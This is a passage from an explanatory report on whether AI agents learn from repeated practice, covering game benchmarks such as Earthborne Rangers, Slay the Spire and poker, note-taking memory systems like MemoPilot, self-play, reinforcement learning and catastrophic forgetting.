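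A gain of five objectives out of 21 closes 24% of the gap to a perfect score if the starting score is zero, and more if it is higher. From a starting score of 6, it would close a third. Either share is far more than the 3% that the best overall system on Continual Learning Bench gained in poker, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, identifies three newer models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, as the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Ou does not include Opus 5.5, although it gained five objectives. That gain may not have appeared in the standard setting, and Epoch AI had by then cut its larger experiments from ten runs to five, which leaves more room for chance.

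Fable 5.2 would probably have scored well in the game even without practice. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it came out on 9 November with a score of 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, five points above the previous record, held by Astra. The new result is that it improved with practice, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 also started higher than the models before them but did not improve with practice.

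Epoch AI observed that more capable models take better notes and have higher learning scores. This fits the earlier experiments with strategy guides, in which weaker models could follow a detailed plan but did not produce one.

Some of what the agents wrote down may have been facts instead of strategy. They replay the same five days and have to discover which achievements count. An agent could gain several objectives just by listing the ones it has found and where to find them, much as the Reflexion agent remembered which desk had the lamp. A fall in fatigue per round would be better evidence of skill, because avoiding fatigue requires good decisions in situations that change with each shuffle of the cards. Epoch AI tracks fatigue, injuries and travel alongside the scores for this kind of analysis.

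Part of the difference between the summer and autumn results may also come from a change in the prompt. Since 21 August, Epoch AI's prompt has stated more clearly that agents must discover the 21 objectives themselves, which gives them a better reason to explore. Most of the older models' published scores predate this change.

### How the human comparison works

Epoch AI collected its human results between 15 July and 15 August. It recruited 15 people through the benchmark creators' personal and professional networks, and two dropped out early. Only some had played Earthborne Rangers before. They played on a text-based website that used the same game engine as the agents' version and showed almost the same information.

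The players earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. They received a 25% bonus for reaching 10 objectives, a score Epoch AI labelled "better than AI" at the time, and another 25% for reaching 15. The best human score so far is a perfect 21. Since Astra's release, leading models have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the best human.

Researchers cannot erase a person's memory and start again, so Epoch AI calculates human learning differently. It subtracts the better result of a player's first two playthroughs from the better result of the two scored playthroughs at the end. The players knew that their early games did not count and may have spent them exploring instead of pursuing objectives, which would make their improvement look larger than it was. This effect is probably small, because Epoch AI reviewed the transcripts and found that people had tried in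 earnest from the start.

Other differences could make the human figure too low. People who already knew the game had less left to learn, and players could stop before their tenth playthrough. Because the group was mixed, the average is a rough measure of how much practice helps a person.

A model can also learn as much as humans do while playing at a different level. On this measure, a model that improves from 10 objectives to 14 has learned as much as a person who improves from 3 to 7. But the model has closed a larger share of its gap to a perfect score, 36% compared with 22%, because it started with a higher score.

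Improvement over ten playthroughs also doesn't show whether the gains would continue. Epoch AI stopped its routine 18-playthrough runs before Fable 5.2 came out, when extra practice did little for any model. Longer runs would be more informative now. If the newest agents kept improving through 20 or 30 games, that would be evidence that lessons can build on one another, as the escalation argument requires. A plateau after five games might mean only that the agents had finished listing the objectives.

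### Slay the Spire

Slay the Spire is a much better-known card game, played on a computer. The player fights up a tower, adding cards to a deck along the way, and the enemies and rewards differ from one game to the next. *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Ou and Chen, 2026) introduced SpireClimb, a benchmark for the game, in October. The best models won more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to win at the easiest setting (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

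This improvement came from newer models replacing older ones, not from practice. The newer models may plan better, or they may know more about a popular game that people have discussed at length online. The rising win rates fit either explanation.

The models' remaining mistakes look strategic. Fujiwara (2026), in *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ*, covers a research paper that tested models including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 on Slay the Spire at the highest difficulty. They struggled in the second half of the game because they played too safely. More dangerous fights give better rewards, so a player who avoids them early can reach the later enemies with a deck that is too weak. The agents in Earthborne Rangers took on too much danger in pursuit of objectives, so advice to be more careful would have helped them but harmed play in Slay the Spire.

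Anthropic ran a test in June 2026 that comes closer to measuring learning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 played Slay the Spire with and without files in which they could keep notes. The files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Because the test compares each model with itself, it largely separates the benefit of memory from starting ability. Anthropic also found that Fable 5 reached the final act three times as often as Opus 4.8, but that figure reflects both memory and starting ability.

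A threefold ratio does not show how large either gain was, because memory could have raised Opus 4.8's score by one point and Fable 5's by three, or by 10 and 30 points respectively. The notes may have helped by reminding the agent of its plan after its context filled up during a game, rather than by carrying lessons from one game to the next. The result is good evidence that the newer model made better use of notes, but weaker evidence that it improved by replaying the game.

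A system that changes its weights can learn Slay the Spire from scratch, though it needs far more practice. 8e9f's *Amber Eye* describes a program that began with almost no knowledge of the game and played about 13.8 million games in a month on a desktop computer. At an hour per game, a person would need nearly 1,600 years of nonstop play to match that. The program then won 90 out of 100 games with one character at the highest difficulty, searching about 262,000 positions before each move. Amber Eye is not a language model, and its test differs from SpireClimb, so its 90% and the language models' 20% are only roughly comparable. Ten playthroughs and a page of notes can't be expected to replace that much training, although a language model starts with the ability to read the rules.

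## Can agents learn to beat a particular opponent?

A poker player or a negotiator has personal habits that no rulebook describes, unlike the enemies in Slay the Spire, which follow the game's rules and are the same for every player. An agent that meets the same opponent repeatedly could learn and exploit their habits. In experiments from 2026, agents often had the evidence they needed but failed to use it. Training them to write better notes helped a great deal, at least against simple opponents.

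### Safe play and exploitation

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move at random with probability 1/3 breaks even on average against any opponent, because there is no pattern to exploit. Game theorists call this an equilibrium strategy. A player can work it out from the rules alone, so using it requires no memory of past games.

The drawback is that random play also breaks even against terrible opponents. Suppose an opponent plays the move that beats your previous move 90% of the time, and splits the other 10% evenly between the other two moves. After you play rock, the opponent will probably play paper, so you should play scissors. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, your average score per round is

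0.90 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.85

Exploiting the opponent's habit earns 255 points over 300 rounds, compared with about zero for random play. The rules don't reveal the habit, so you have to observe it in earlier play or hear about it from someone who has. Exploiting it is also risky, because your own moves then repeat the cycle rock, scissors, paper, and an opponent who notices can win every round.

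Language models can find habits like this within one long game. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (2026), Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues had four models play 300-round games against 15 bots with exploitable patterns, including the one above. The strongest models won more often than the 411 people who had played the same bots, and they beat more complex bots. Six months earlier, *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) had found that an agent built on GPT-4o only roughly matched people. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes a similar process in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where betraying a partner who always cooperates earns the most points. In one game, the model became much more likely to betray its partner once it had settled, in its reasoning, on what kind of player it faced.

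These experiments all tested learning within a single game. To use what it has learned in the next game, an agent needs a memory.

### MemoPilot: training the note-taker

Agents gained little from their history in Continual Learning Bench's poker task, even though each opponent's habits were fixed. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Player to Master*, treated the writing of memories as a skill that a model could be trained in. Their system, MemoPilot (June 2026), divides the work between two models:

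1. The player, whose weights stay fixed, plays a game against an opponent.
2. The memory model reads the record of the game and the previous memory, then writes a new memory of at most 512 tokens. This contains an analysis of the game, a list of hypotheses about the opponent with the evidence for each, and instructions for the next game.
3. The player reads only the instructions and plays again.

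Cai and colleagues trained the memory model by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that lead to high scores more likely. They ran sixteen copies of the process against the same opponent and rewarded a memory if the next game went better than the average across the copies. When they instead rewarded each memory based on the results of all later games, the poker score was 0.61 rather than 2.03, probably because luck in the later deals obscured the effect of any one memory.

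Each rock-paper-scissors game had six rounds, and the score was the number of rounds won minus the number lost. The poker variant was limit hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed. Each poker game had two hands with the same cards, and the players swapped seats between hands so that neither benefited from a better deal. The score was the player's total profit in chips. All scores are averages over five consecutive games, the first played without any memory.

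The opponents were copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, with written instructions. One rock-paper-scissors opponent opens with scissors. If your last move beat its own, it plays the move that beats yours. Otherwise it repeats its last move. One poker opponent plays passively until the fourth shared card, then raises as much as it can with any pair or draw. Cai and colleagues trained on 77 opponents and tested on 41 others, 32 in rock-paper-scissors and nine in poker. The test opponents had similar aims but different triggers, so the memory model could not succeed by recognising an opponent from training.

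The smaller player in the table is Qwen2.5-14B, and the larger is Qwen3-235B, which played no part in the training.

| Memory | Rock-paper-scissors, smaller player | Rock-paper-scissors, larger player | Hold'em, smaller player | Hold'em, larger player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.44 | −1.36 | −1.46 |
| Full history | 0.02 | 0.03 | −1.22 | −1.45 |
| Reflexion | 0.61 | 0.53 | −1.27 | −0.85 |
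| Untrained Qwen2.5-14B | 0.21 | 0.34 | −0.23 | −0.29 |
| Untrained DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.64 | 1.46 | −0.78 | −0.60 |
| Untrained Gemini 3 Flash | 0.45 | 0.54 | −1.26 | 1.16 |
| MemoPilot | 3.28 | 3.27 | 2.03 | 1.31 |

In rock-paper-scissors, MemoPilot's normalized gain with the smaller player was 51%. Every method faced the same opponents, and the full history contained every earlier move, yet players who read it did worse than players with no memory. The evidence was therefore available, but models not trained to write memories mostly failed to use it. DeepSeek's memories did help somewhat in rock-paper-scissors, though, and Gemini's were nearly as good as MemoPilot's when the larger player used them in poker. Cai and colleagues did not test the leading models of late 2026, which may write much better memories.

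Without memory, the larger player did no better than the smaller one, but it gained almost as much from MemoPilot. The memory model had therefore learned to write advice that a different player could also follow.

### Why a correct description was not enough

When Cai and colleagues gave the smaller player the opponent's actual instructions, its scores rose only to 0.75 in rock-paper-scissors and −0.48 in poker. A counter-strategy written by experienced human players did better, at 1.00 and 1.08, but still fell well short of MemoPilot. The player had trouble turning a true statement about its opponent into good moves. This matters for the escalation argument because it shows that an agent can keep a correct lesson and still not benefit from it.

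Most of MemoPilot's advantage remained when another model rewrote the memories in ordinary English, so it did not depend on peculiar wording. MemoPilot may have outperformed the human plan because it revised its advice after each result, while the human plan never changed. In rock-paper-scissors, a simpler explanation may be that the memory just listed winning moves. If an opponent follows a fixed rule and starts afresh each game, six moves that beat it once will beat it again. The scores don't show whether a memory contains such a list or reflects an understanding of the opponent's rule. Poker is a better test because the cards change.

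Another experiment gives some idea of what the memories contained. The smaller player played five games against one opponent, then five scored games against either the same opponent or a new one, keeping its memory throughout.

| Earlier games | Rock-paper-scissors | Hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.28 | 2.03 |
| Five against a different opponent | 2.56 | 3.26 |
| Five against the same opponent | 5.22 | 3.58 |

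In rock-paper-scissors, the lessons were specific to the opponent. Experience against the same opponent brought the score close to the maximum, while experience against a different one lowered it. In poker, practice against a different opponent helped almost as much as practice against the same one, so much of the poker advice was probably general. In one example, the instructions were to raise more often and not to fold to the opponent's raises, which could work against many opponents that all run on the same small model. Such general advice is useful, but it is weaker evidence that the agent can work out how a particular opponent plays.

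### Poker agents with notebooks

Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, looked for signs that untrained agents model their opponents in poker. They ran 20 sessions, each with three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 playing up to 100 hands, and let the agents keep notes in half of the sessions. The agents with notes soon described their opponents and then predicted their play, for example by writing that a player who bets and then checks probably has a weak hand. One agent noted that an opponent folded to aggressive betting late in a hand, and later successfully bluffed that opponent with a nine and a six.

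Lin and Hou concluded that memory is necessary for this kind of modelling, because agents without it scored zero on their scale in every session. But they scored agents by reading their memory files, and the agents without memory were not allowed to create any. Such an agent would have scored zero even if it had worked out its opponents' habits from the hands in its context.

The evidence from actual play is weaker. Agents with notes followed a standard chart of which hands to play 67% of the time, compared with 79% for agents without them. The chart suits larger tables than these three-player games, so departing from it could be good or bad. Of 56 labels that agents gave their opponents, 31 pointed in the right direction, which is no better than chance. Agents' play did not change significantly after they wrote a label (p = 0.26). The gap between the richest and poorest player was about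 twice as wide in sessions with notes, but this too could be chance (p = 0.15). Even a real difference would not show that notes help, since everyone at the table had them. More encouragingly, agents used stronger language about opponents who played more unusually. All the players were the same model, so there may have been few real differences to find.

*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) seated different models at the same table. The models' notes sometimes clearly influenced their decisions. In one hand, Claude Opus 4.6 held an ace and a queen and raised heavily because it had noted that a certain opponent folds to such raises, and the opponent folded. To measure the overall effect, Singla and colleagues had three models play ten sessions of ten hands with memory from earlier play and ten sessions without it, using the same deals.

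| Model | Average chips per session, condition A | Average chips per session, condition B | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +130.0 | +15.4 | 0.120 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −53.5 | −11.0 | 0.087 |
| Kimi K2 | −64.3 | +45.1 | 0.099 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Condition A had the memory according to the main text, but condition B had it according to the detailed results, so memory may have helped GPT-5.4 and hurt the other two, or the reverse. Even with clear labels, ten sessions would be too few, because GPT-5.4's results varied so much that reliably detecting a 115-chip difference would take about thirty pairs of sessions.

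### Simulating the other negotiator

In negotiation, unlike poker, both sides can gain. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) studies a game in which a seller has an item that cost 43 and a buyer can pay up to 63. Neither knows the other's figure. If they agree on 50, the seller gains 7 and the buyer gains 13, but if they don't agree, both get nothing. Liu and colleagues prove that no single strategy is the best reply to every opponent, so an agent that doesn't adapt will do badly against some of them.

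Giving agents their full history did not clearly make them adapt. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated 20 times, the first agent's rewards in the last five rounds were mostly about the same as in the first five. Both agents may still have learned, because both had the history and their improvements could have cancelled out.

Liu and colleagues then added a procedure that the agent follows before every message, without changing the weights. A second model reads the past negotiations, summarises how the opponent behaves and plays the opponent's part. The agent drafts five messages based on different strategies, simulates the rest of the negotiation after each one, and sends the message with the best simulated result.

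The procedure outperformed the ordinary agent in all twelve combinations of three further models, two games and two roles. Some of the gain came from considering more options, since scoring the drafts without simulating the opponent worked almost as well when Qwen3 was the seller. The better evidence of learning is that the simulated opponent identified the best message more accurately as the history grew. The buyer also still did well when the seller's cost changed every time, so it had not just memorised a number. Asking the model to carry out the whole procedure in a single stretch of reasoning usually worked less well, which suggests that these models had the necessary abilities but did not combine them without help from the harness.

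### Guidance that comes from experts

An agent can also play better poker without learning anything from its games. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, May 2026) gives the agent advice that experienced players wrote in advance. Before each decision, ordinary software classifies the agent's hand, the shared cards and the betting so far. It then selects the advice for that situation and narrows the options, and the model makes the final choice.

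Li and colleagues tested this against GTO Wizard, a program that plays close to equilibrium in two-player no-limit hold'em. GPT-5.5 lost 132 thousandths of a big blind per hand on its own and 57 with the guidance. Claude Opus 4.6's losses fell from 204 to 80. A program that followed the rules without a language model also lost 132, so GPT-5.5 and the rules did better together than either did alone.

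Part of the benefit came from preventing basic errors. Li and colleagues cite a hand in which Opus 4.6, playing without the guidance, held three fours but reasoned as if it had a king, a queen and no pair. The rest of the benefit fits Epoch AI's experience with Earthborne Rangers, where agents gained more from a specific plan than from general tips. But PokerSkill has no memory of earlier hands, so it would not adapt to an opponent even after thousands of hands. This matters little against a near-equilibrium program, which has hardly any habits to exploit, but it means PokerSkill would repeatedly fail to take advantage of a player who never bluffs.

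### Opponents that learn too

Most of MemoPilot's opponents kept the same habits for all five games, but a real opponent may notice that it is losing and change its play. Cai and colleagues tested this in poker. MemoPilot's score fell from 2.03 to 1.76 when the opponent changed every five games, and to 1.21 when it changed every two. Against an opponent with its own memory, the score was 1.25. All three scores are still far better than −1.36. However, the opponent's memories came from untrained DeepSeek-V3.2, which had not helped MemoPilot's own player much in poker, so a more capable opponent could lower the score further.

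This is another case of the conflict between stability and plasticity. MemoPilot collects evidence over several games to avoid overreacting to one lucky hand, but this slows its response when an opponent deliberately reverses strategy.

An agent facing an adaptive opponent also has to work out what the opponent expects it to do. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested this in October with a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The opponents were programs that updated their expectations by known rules, so the agent's estimates could be checked against the opponents' actual expectations. GPT-5.4 picked the best action in 66.7% of 54 decisions when it relied on its own estimate of what the opponent expected, and in 96.3% when it was given the true figure. Its estimates were less accurate than always guessing 50%. Letting it keep a memory did not consistently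 improve its forecasts, although that test covered only six matches.

GPT-5.4 could thus use information about its opponent but struggled to obtain it, whereas MemoPilot's smaller player gained little even from a correct description. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but as models improve, the main obstacle may shift from using such information to obtaining it. Xie and colleagues also caution that winning more does not prove that an agent understands its opponent. With only two hiding places, an agent that is 51% sure of its opponent's choice makes the same move as one that is 99% sure.

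Two recent designs try to make adaptation less risky. In *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), an agent adopts a revised strategy only if it clearly outscores the old one against saved versions of past opponents. This guards against lucky results, but an opponent's next strategy may not resemble its earlier ones. *SAGE* (2026) instead gives the model an equilibrium strategy as a reference and a running estimate of the opponent's habits, so that the model can stay close to this safe strategy until it has a good reason to deviate.

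## Does training on its own attempts give a model lasting skill?

In almost all of these experiments the acting model's weights stayed fixed, so its lessons had to fit into text it could reread. A developer can instead change the weights by training the model on the record of its attempts. The agent then starts every episode with the lessons in its weights and doesn't need to retrieve them, but the change can affect everything else the model does. This training often raises scores, though it is harder to establish whether it creates new abilities and whether the gains last and build up when the training is repeated.

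### Fine-tuning on successful attempts

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every action it could write next. Fine-tuning on a trajectory adjusts the weights so that the actions in it become more probable. Formally, it reduces a quantity called the loss:

loss = −Σ log P(action, given everything the agent had seen by then)

The sum covers every action in the trajectory. An action that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3. Training therefore has the strongest effect on moves that the model rarely makes.

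The simplest way to learn from experience is to fine-tune on the successes and discard the rest. STaR, a method that Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, did this with reasoning problems whose answers were known:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each problem.
2. The researchers keep the reasoning that led to a correct answer.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, they show it the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads there.
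4. They fine-tune on everything they kept and repeat the process with the improved model.

The same method works for agents, with successful trajectories in place of correct reasoning. But filtering only by outcome also keeps lucky guesses and the wasted moves in successful runs. The model learns nothing from failures unless someone knows the right answer, as in step 3. If nobody has completed a task, there is no successful trajectory to train on, so the agent has to start with an easier version.

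### Reinforcement learning on groups of attempts

Reinforcement learning also uses the failures. In one common version, the model attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each score with the group's average:

advantage = score − average score of the group

Suppose four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. The update makes the actions in the first and fourth attempts more likely and those in the second and third less likely. Cai and colleagues trained MemoPilot's memory model with a comparison like this.

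Every action in an attempt gets the same credit, so a blunder in a game the agent won also becomes more likely. This should average out over many attempts, since blunders occur more often in losses.

The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same score, because all the advantages are zero. If the model succeeds with probability p, a group of four contains both a success and a failure with probability 1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴. That is 87.5% when p is 0.5, but only 4% when p is 0.01. The method is therefore most efficient on tasks the model can already do some of the time. For much harder tasks, a developer usually has to supply tasks of intermediate difficulty or give partial credit.

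### Self-play

In a two-player game, the opponent can provide the intermediate steps. A model that trains by self-play faces a copy of itself, so its opponent improves whenever it does. It also wins about half its games, so it continues to get both wins and losses to learn from. AlphaZero learned board games this way.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models through self-play. One model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simplified form of poker) and a negotiation game. It trained without examples of human play, receiving 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Because one side can have a built-in advantage, SPIRAL subtracts from each score a running average of that side's results in that game. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.3, a win from that side counts as 0.7 and a loss as −1.3. Without this correction, the model gradually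 stopped writing out its reasoning and did worse on general reasoning tests.

To see whether the skill transferred, Liu and colleagues included three games the model had not trained on. The table shows win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The base model has learned only to predict text, while the instruct model has been trained to follow instructions but not with SPIRAL.

| Game | Used in training? | Base model | After SPIRAL | Instruct model |
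|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Yes | 17.5% | 54.3% | 52.7% |
| Kuhn poker | Yes | 21.5% | 53.9% | 48.5% |
| Negotiation | Yes | 15.6% | 33.2% | 46.2% |
| Snake | No | 7.8% | 31.6% | 25.2% |
| Pig Dice | No | 0.2% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Truth and Deception | No | 49.6% | 84.0% | 75.5% |

Much of the large improvement on unfamiliar games may not be strategic. The base model did worse than random play at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker. It scored 0.2% at a dice game where even a poor player should sometimes get lucky, which suggests that it often failed to make a valid move. The instruct model averaged 57.6% over the six games and the SPIRAL-trained model averaged 59.5%, so ordinary instruction training achieved nearly as much as SPIRAL.

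SPIRAL also improved performance outside games. It raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge from 34.0% to 44.5%. Self-play on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4%, while fine-tuning on 25,000 games played by a larger model raised it only to 39.7%. Models that had already received more training gained much less, with increases of 2.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.4 for a model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. This may be because self-play partly brings out abilities that other kinds of training also bring out.

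Self-play did better than practice against a fixed opponent. A model trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning scores rose less than the self-play model's and then levelled off. Liu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to exploit that one opponent. They also cite the self-play model's steady win rate of 51% to 52% against a slightly older copy of itself as a sign of continued learning, but this is weak evidence because a model that had stopped improving would also win about half the time.

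### New ability or greater reliability?

A model that solves more problems after training may have gained a new ability, or it may just use an old one more reliably. Researchers try to distinguish these by comparing pass@1, the success rate with one try, with pass@k, the rate of at least one success in k tries. If the original model finds a correct solution in 256 tries, it arguably had the ability already. If only the trained model finds one, training probably added the ability.

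The two measures can move in opposite directions. For example, suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on a single try. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@128 is 1 − 0.95¹²⁸, or 99.9%. If training raises the chance to 90% on 60 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest, pass@1 rises to 54% but pass@128 falls to 60%. The trained model is far more useful in practice, but it can no longer solve 40 of the problems.

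*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one try, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 tries than its trained version did.

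A model can also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, and more tries mean more lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. Luck does not explain the result, at least on these problems, because the base model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved. The trained model had done so for 23 of the 25 that it rarely solved.

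They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, but doesn't add new kinds of reasoning. They found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did extend what a model could solve. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, mostly on problems that end in a single answer. They suggested that longer training, better exploration and many-step interaction with an environment might produce new abilities, and those are the conditions under which agents learn.

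Training with rewards need not narrow what a model can do. The best recent evidence for this comes from *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026), whose method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. The method first uses repeated sampling to find problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model can solve. A teacher then gives guidance on those problems, and reinforcement learning makes the new reasoning reliable.

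The two findings are compatible, because the teacher may be what makes the 2026 method work, and Yue and colleagues had already found that a teacher can extend a model's range. Neither result shows a language model gaining new abilities through its own attempts alone.

Other learning systems have gained lasting skill by training on their own attempts. AlphaZero and Amber Eye, the Slay the Spire program, started with almost no skill, so their ability must have come mainly from training. But Amber Eye needed millions of games, while SPIRAL's training used about 51,000 samples of play. The dispute is over whether the amounts and kinds of reinforcement learning used on language models have also created skill.

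Greater reliability can let an agent complete long plans that it almost never finished before, even if no single step is new. If a plan has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the plan about 1% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes the plan about 67% of the time. For incremental escalation, this improvement matters at least as much as whether any one step was within the base model's range. This argument assumes that the agent can learn each step separately or at least get credit for partial progress.

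### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a model again after every batch of experience can damage skills it learned earlier, because the same weights serve many tasks and the loss for a new task does not penalise getting worse at the others. Researchers call severe damage of this kind catastrophic forgetting. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes it as learning new tasks at the expense of proficiency on old ones. An agent that keeps written notes can also stop using a lesson, but the note is still in the file, whereas an agent that overwrites its weights may have nothing left to recover.

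One way to reduce forgetting is to change fewer weights. Sparse memory fine-tuning, which Jessy Lin and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses a model with a large bank of small memory slots. For each new fact, it updates only the slots that the fact activates much more than ordinary text does. Learning a set of new facts cut scores on a test of older knowledge by 89% with ordinary fine-tuning and by 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. The experiment used facts, which are easier to confine to a few slots than a general habit such as planning ahead.

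Self-distillation limits how much training changes the model's behaviour. The same model acts as a teacher, with a lesson or an example in its context, and as a student, without one. The student attempts the task, and training moves its probabilities at each step towards the teacher's. Because the student generates the training text, the update should interfere less with what the model already does. Shenfeld and colleagues proposed this in January 2026 as a method for continual learning.

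SEAL, a method Adam Zweiger and colleagues introduced in 2025, has a language model write its own training material. The model reads a passage and writes text based on it, such as a list of implications. The system fine-tunes a copy of the model on that text and tests the copy without the passage. If the copy's score improves, the system trains the model to write that way more often.

The sleep framework, from Google, builds on SEAL and adds protection against forgetting. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, divide the model's memory into blocks that update at different speeds. Before new experience overwrites a fast block, the model stops taking input and goes through two stages:

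1. In consolidation, the system adds a small set of new weights to the next, slower block. It freezes the other weights and trains the new ones until the enlarged model reproduces what the old model would have said.
2. In "dreaming", the model writes practice material, as in SEAL. The system selects the most promising pieces and rewards those that improve a copy of the model.

The table shows how well models answered questions about passages they could no longer see. The second column gives results for models trained on 200 passages together.

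| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning without self-written material | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from the self-written material, which SEAL already had. The model also trained on the 200 passages in a single run, so the table does not show the effect of repeated updates. Behrouz and colleagues note that repeating SEAL's updates may cause forgetting.

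A translation test measured forgetting more directly by having models learn two languages absent from their training, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied only on its context lost most of what it had gained, and a fine-tuned model forgot at least one of the languages. A model with three consolidation stages did almost as well as when it learned each language separately.

These results are promising, but they come from a sequence of only two languages. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, which announced the work in October 2026, presents it as a way to integrate new facts and improve reasoning. The experiments do not cover an agent that learns from its own episodes in a game or a job. Consolidation also uses up spare weights, so a model that consolidated many times would eventually have to reuse some.

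### Three rounds of learning from experience

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the test that bears most directly on accumulation in *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*. In June 2026, they gave small web-search agents three rounds of training on their own experience. In each round, the agent answered questions from a collection of 15,000, a model summarised its attempts as written lessons, and training moved the lessons into the weights. The next round began with the updated agent.

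Chen and colleagues varied three things. The lessons were either records of particular cases or general principles. The teacher was given either all the lessons throughout or only those relevant to its current step. The student trained either on its own attempts with the teacher's corrections or on complete successful attempts by the teacher. Training the student on its own attempts, known as self-distillation, had worked well in single-round experiments.

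Records of particular cases improved performance in the first round, but in later rounds performance fell below that of the original model. Nearly all of these records contained names or phrases from one specific question. General principles helped for longer, much as short lessons transferred better than full records in Hu and colleagues' memory experiments.

The next table shows the percentage of questions Qwen3-4B answered correctly on WebWalkerQA, a test similar to some of the training questions. All the lessons are general principles. Without training, the model scored 16.6%.

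| Lessons written by | Lessons shown to the teacher | Attempts used for training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | All | Student's | 29.0% | 22.5% | 19.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | All | Teacher's | 25.9% | 31.0% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Relevant ones | Student's | 35.0% | 32.4% | 31.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Relevant ones | Teacher's | 30.6% | 30.7% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-4B itself | All | Teacher's | 21.0% | 18.7% | 8.5% |
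| Qwen3-4B itself | Relevant ones | Teacher's | 29.0% | 28.5% | 30.0% |

Every version improved in the first round, so a one-round experiment would have missed the later decline. Two versions ended below the untrained model. Showing the teacher every lesson did the most harm. In one comparison after three rounds, agents trained this way answered without searching in 64% of cases, while agents trained with relevant lessons never did. Advice about when to stop and answer is useful near the end of a search, but giving it from the start can teach the agent to skip the search.

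The choice of attempts mattered less. With relevant lessons, the score fell slowly from 35.0% to 31.5% when the student trained on its own attempts, still close to the best final score. Only some of the versions collapsed, although Chen and colleagues use that word for the general pattern. They attribute the decline to the fact that a teacher correcting a student's attempt can only comment on a search that has already gone wrong, whereas a complete successful attempt shows a good search from start to finish.

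The best recipe kept its gains, but there is little sign that they compounded. With DeepSeek's lessons, the score rose by 14.0 points in the first round and by 2.5 in the next two combined. With the model's own lessons, it rose by 12.4 and then 1.0, and a one-point gain could be chance. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks that was not part of the training, the best version went from 13.6% to 29.8% in one round and reached 33.3% after three. These results are stronger evidence that experience can produce a lasting improvement than that one improvement leads to the next. But every round drew on the same collection of questions, so the agents may have run out of new things to learn from it.

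Chen and colleagues also did not report a version trained on successful attempts made without lessons, so STaR might have achieved some of the same gain. They describe the teacher in the main text as the student model with lessons in its context, but state in an appendix that DeepSeek-V4 generated the teacher's attempts. If it did, the small model was partly learning from a much stronger one, and Yue and colleagues found that such training can extend a model's abilities. All three benchmarks require answering questions with tools, so the results don't show whether the agents got worse at other kinds of tasks.

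### Who runs the loop

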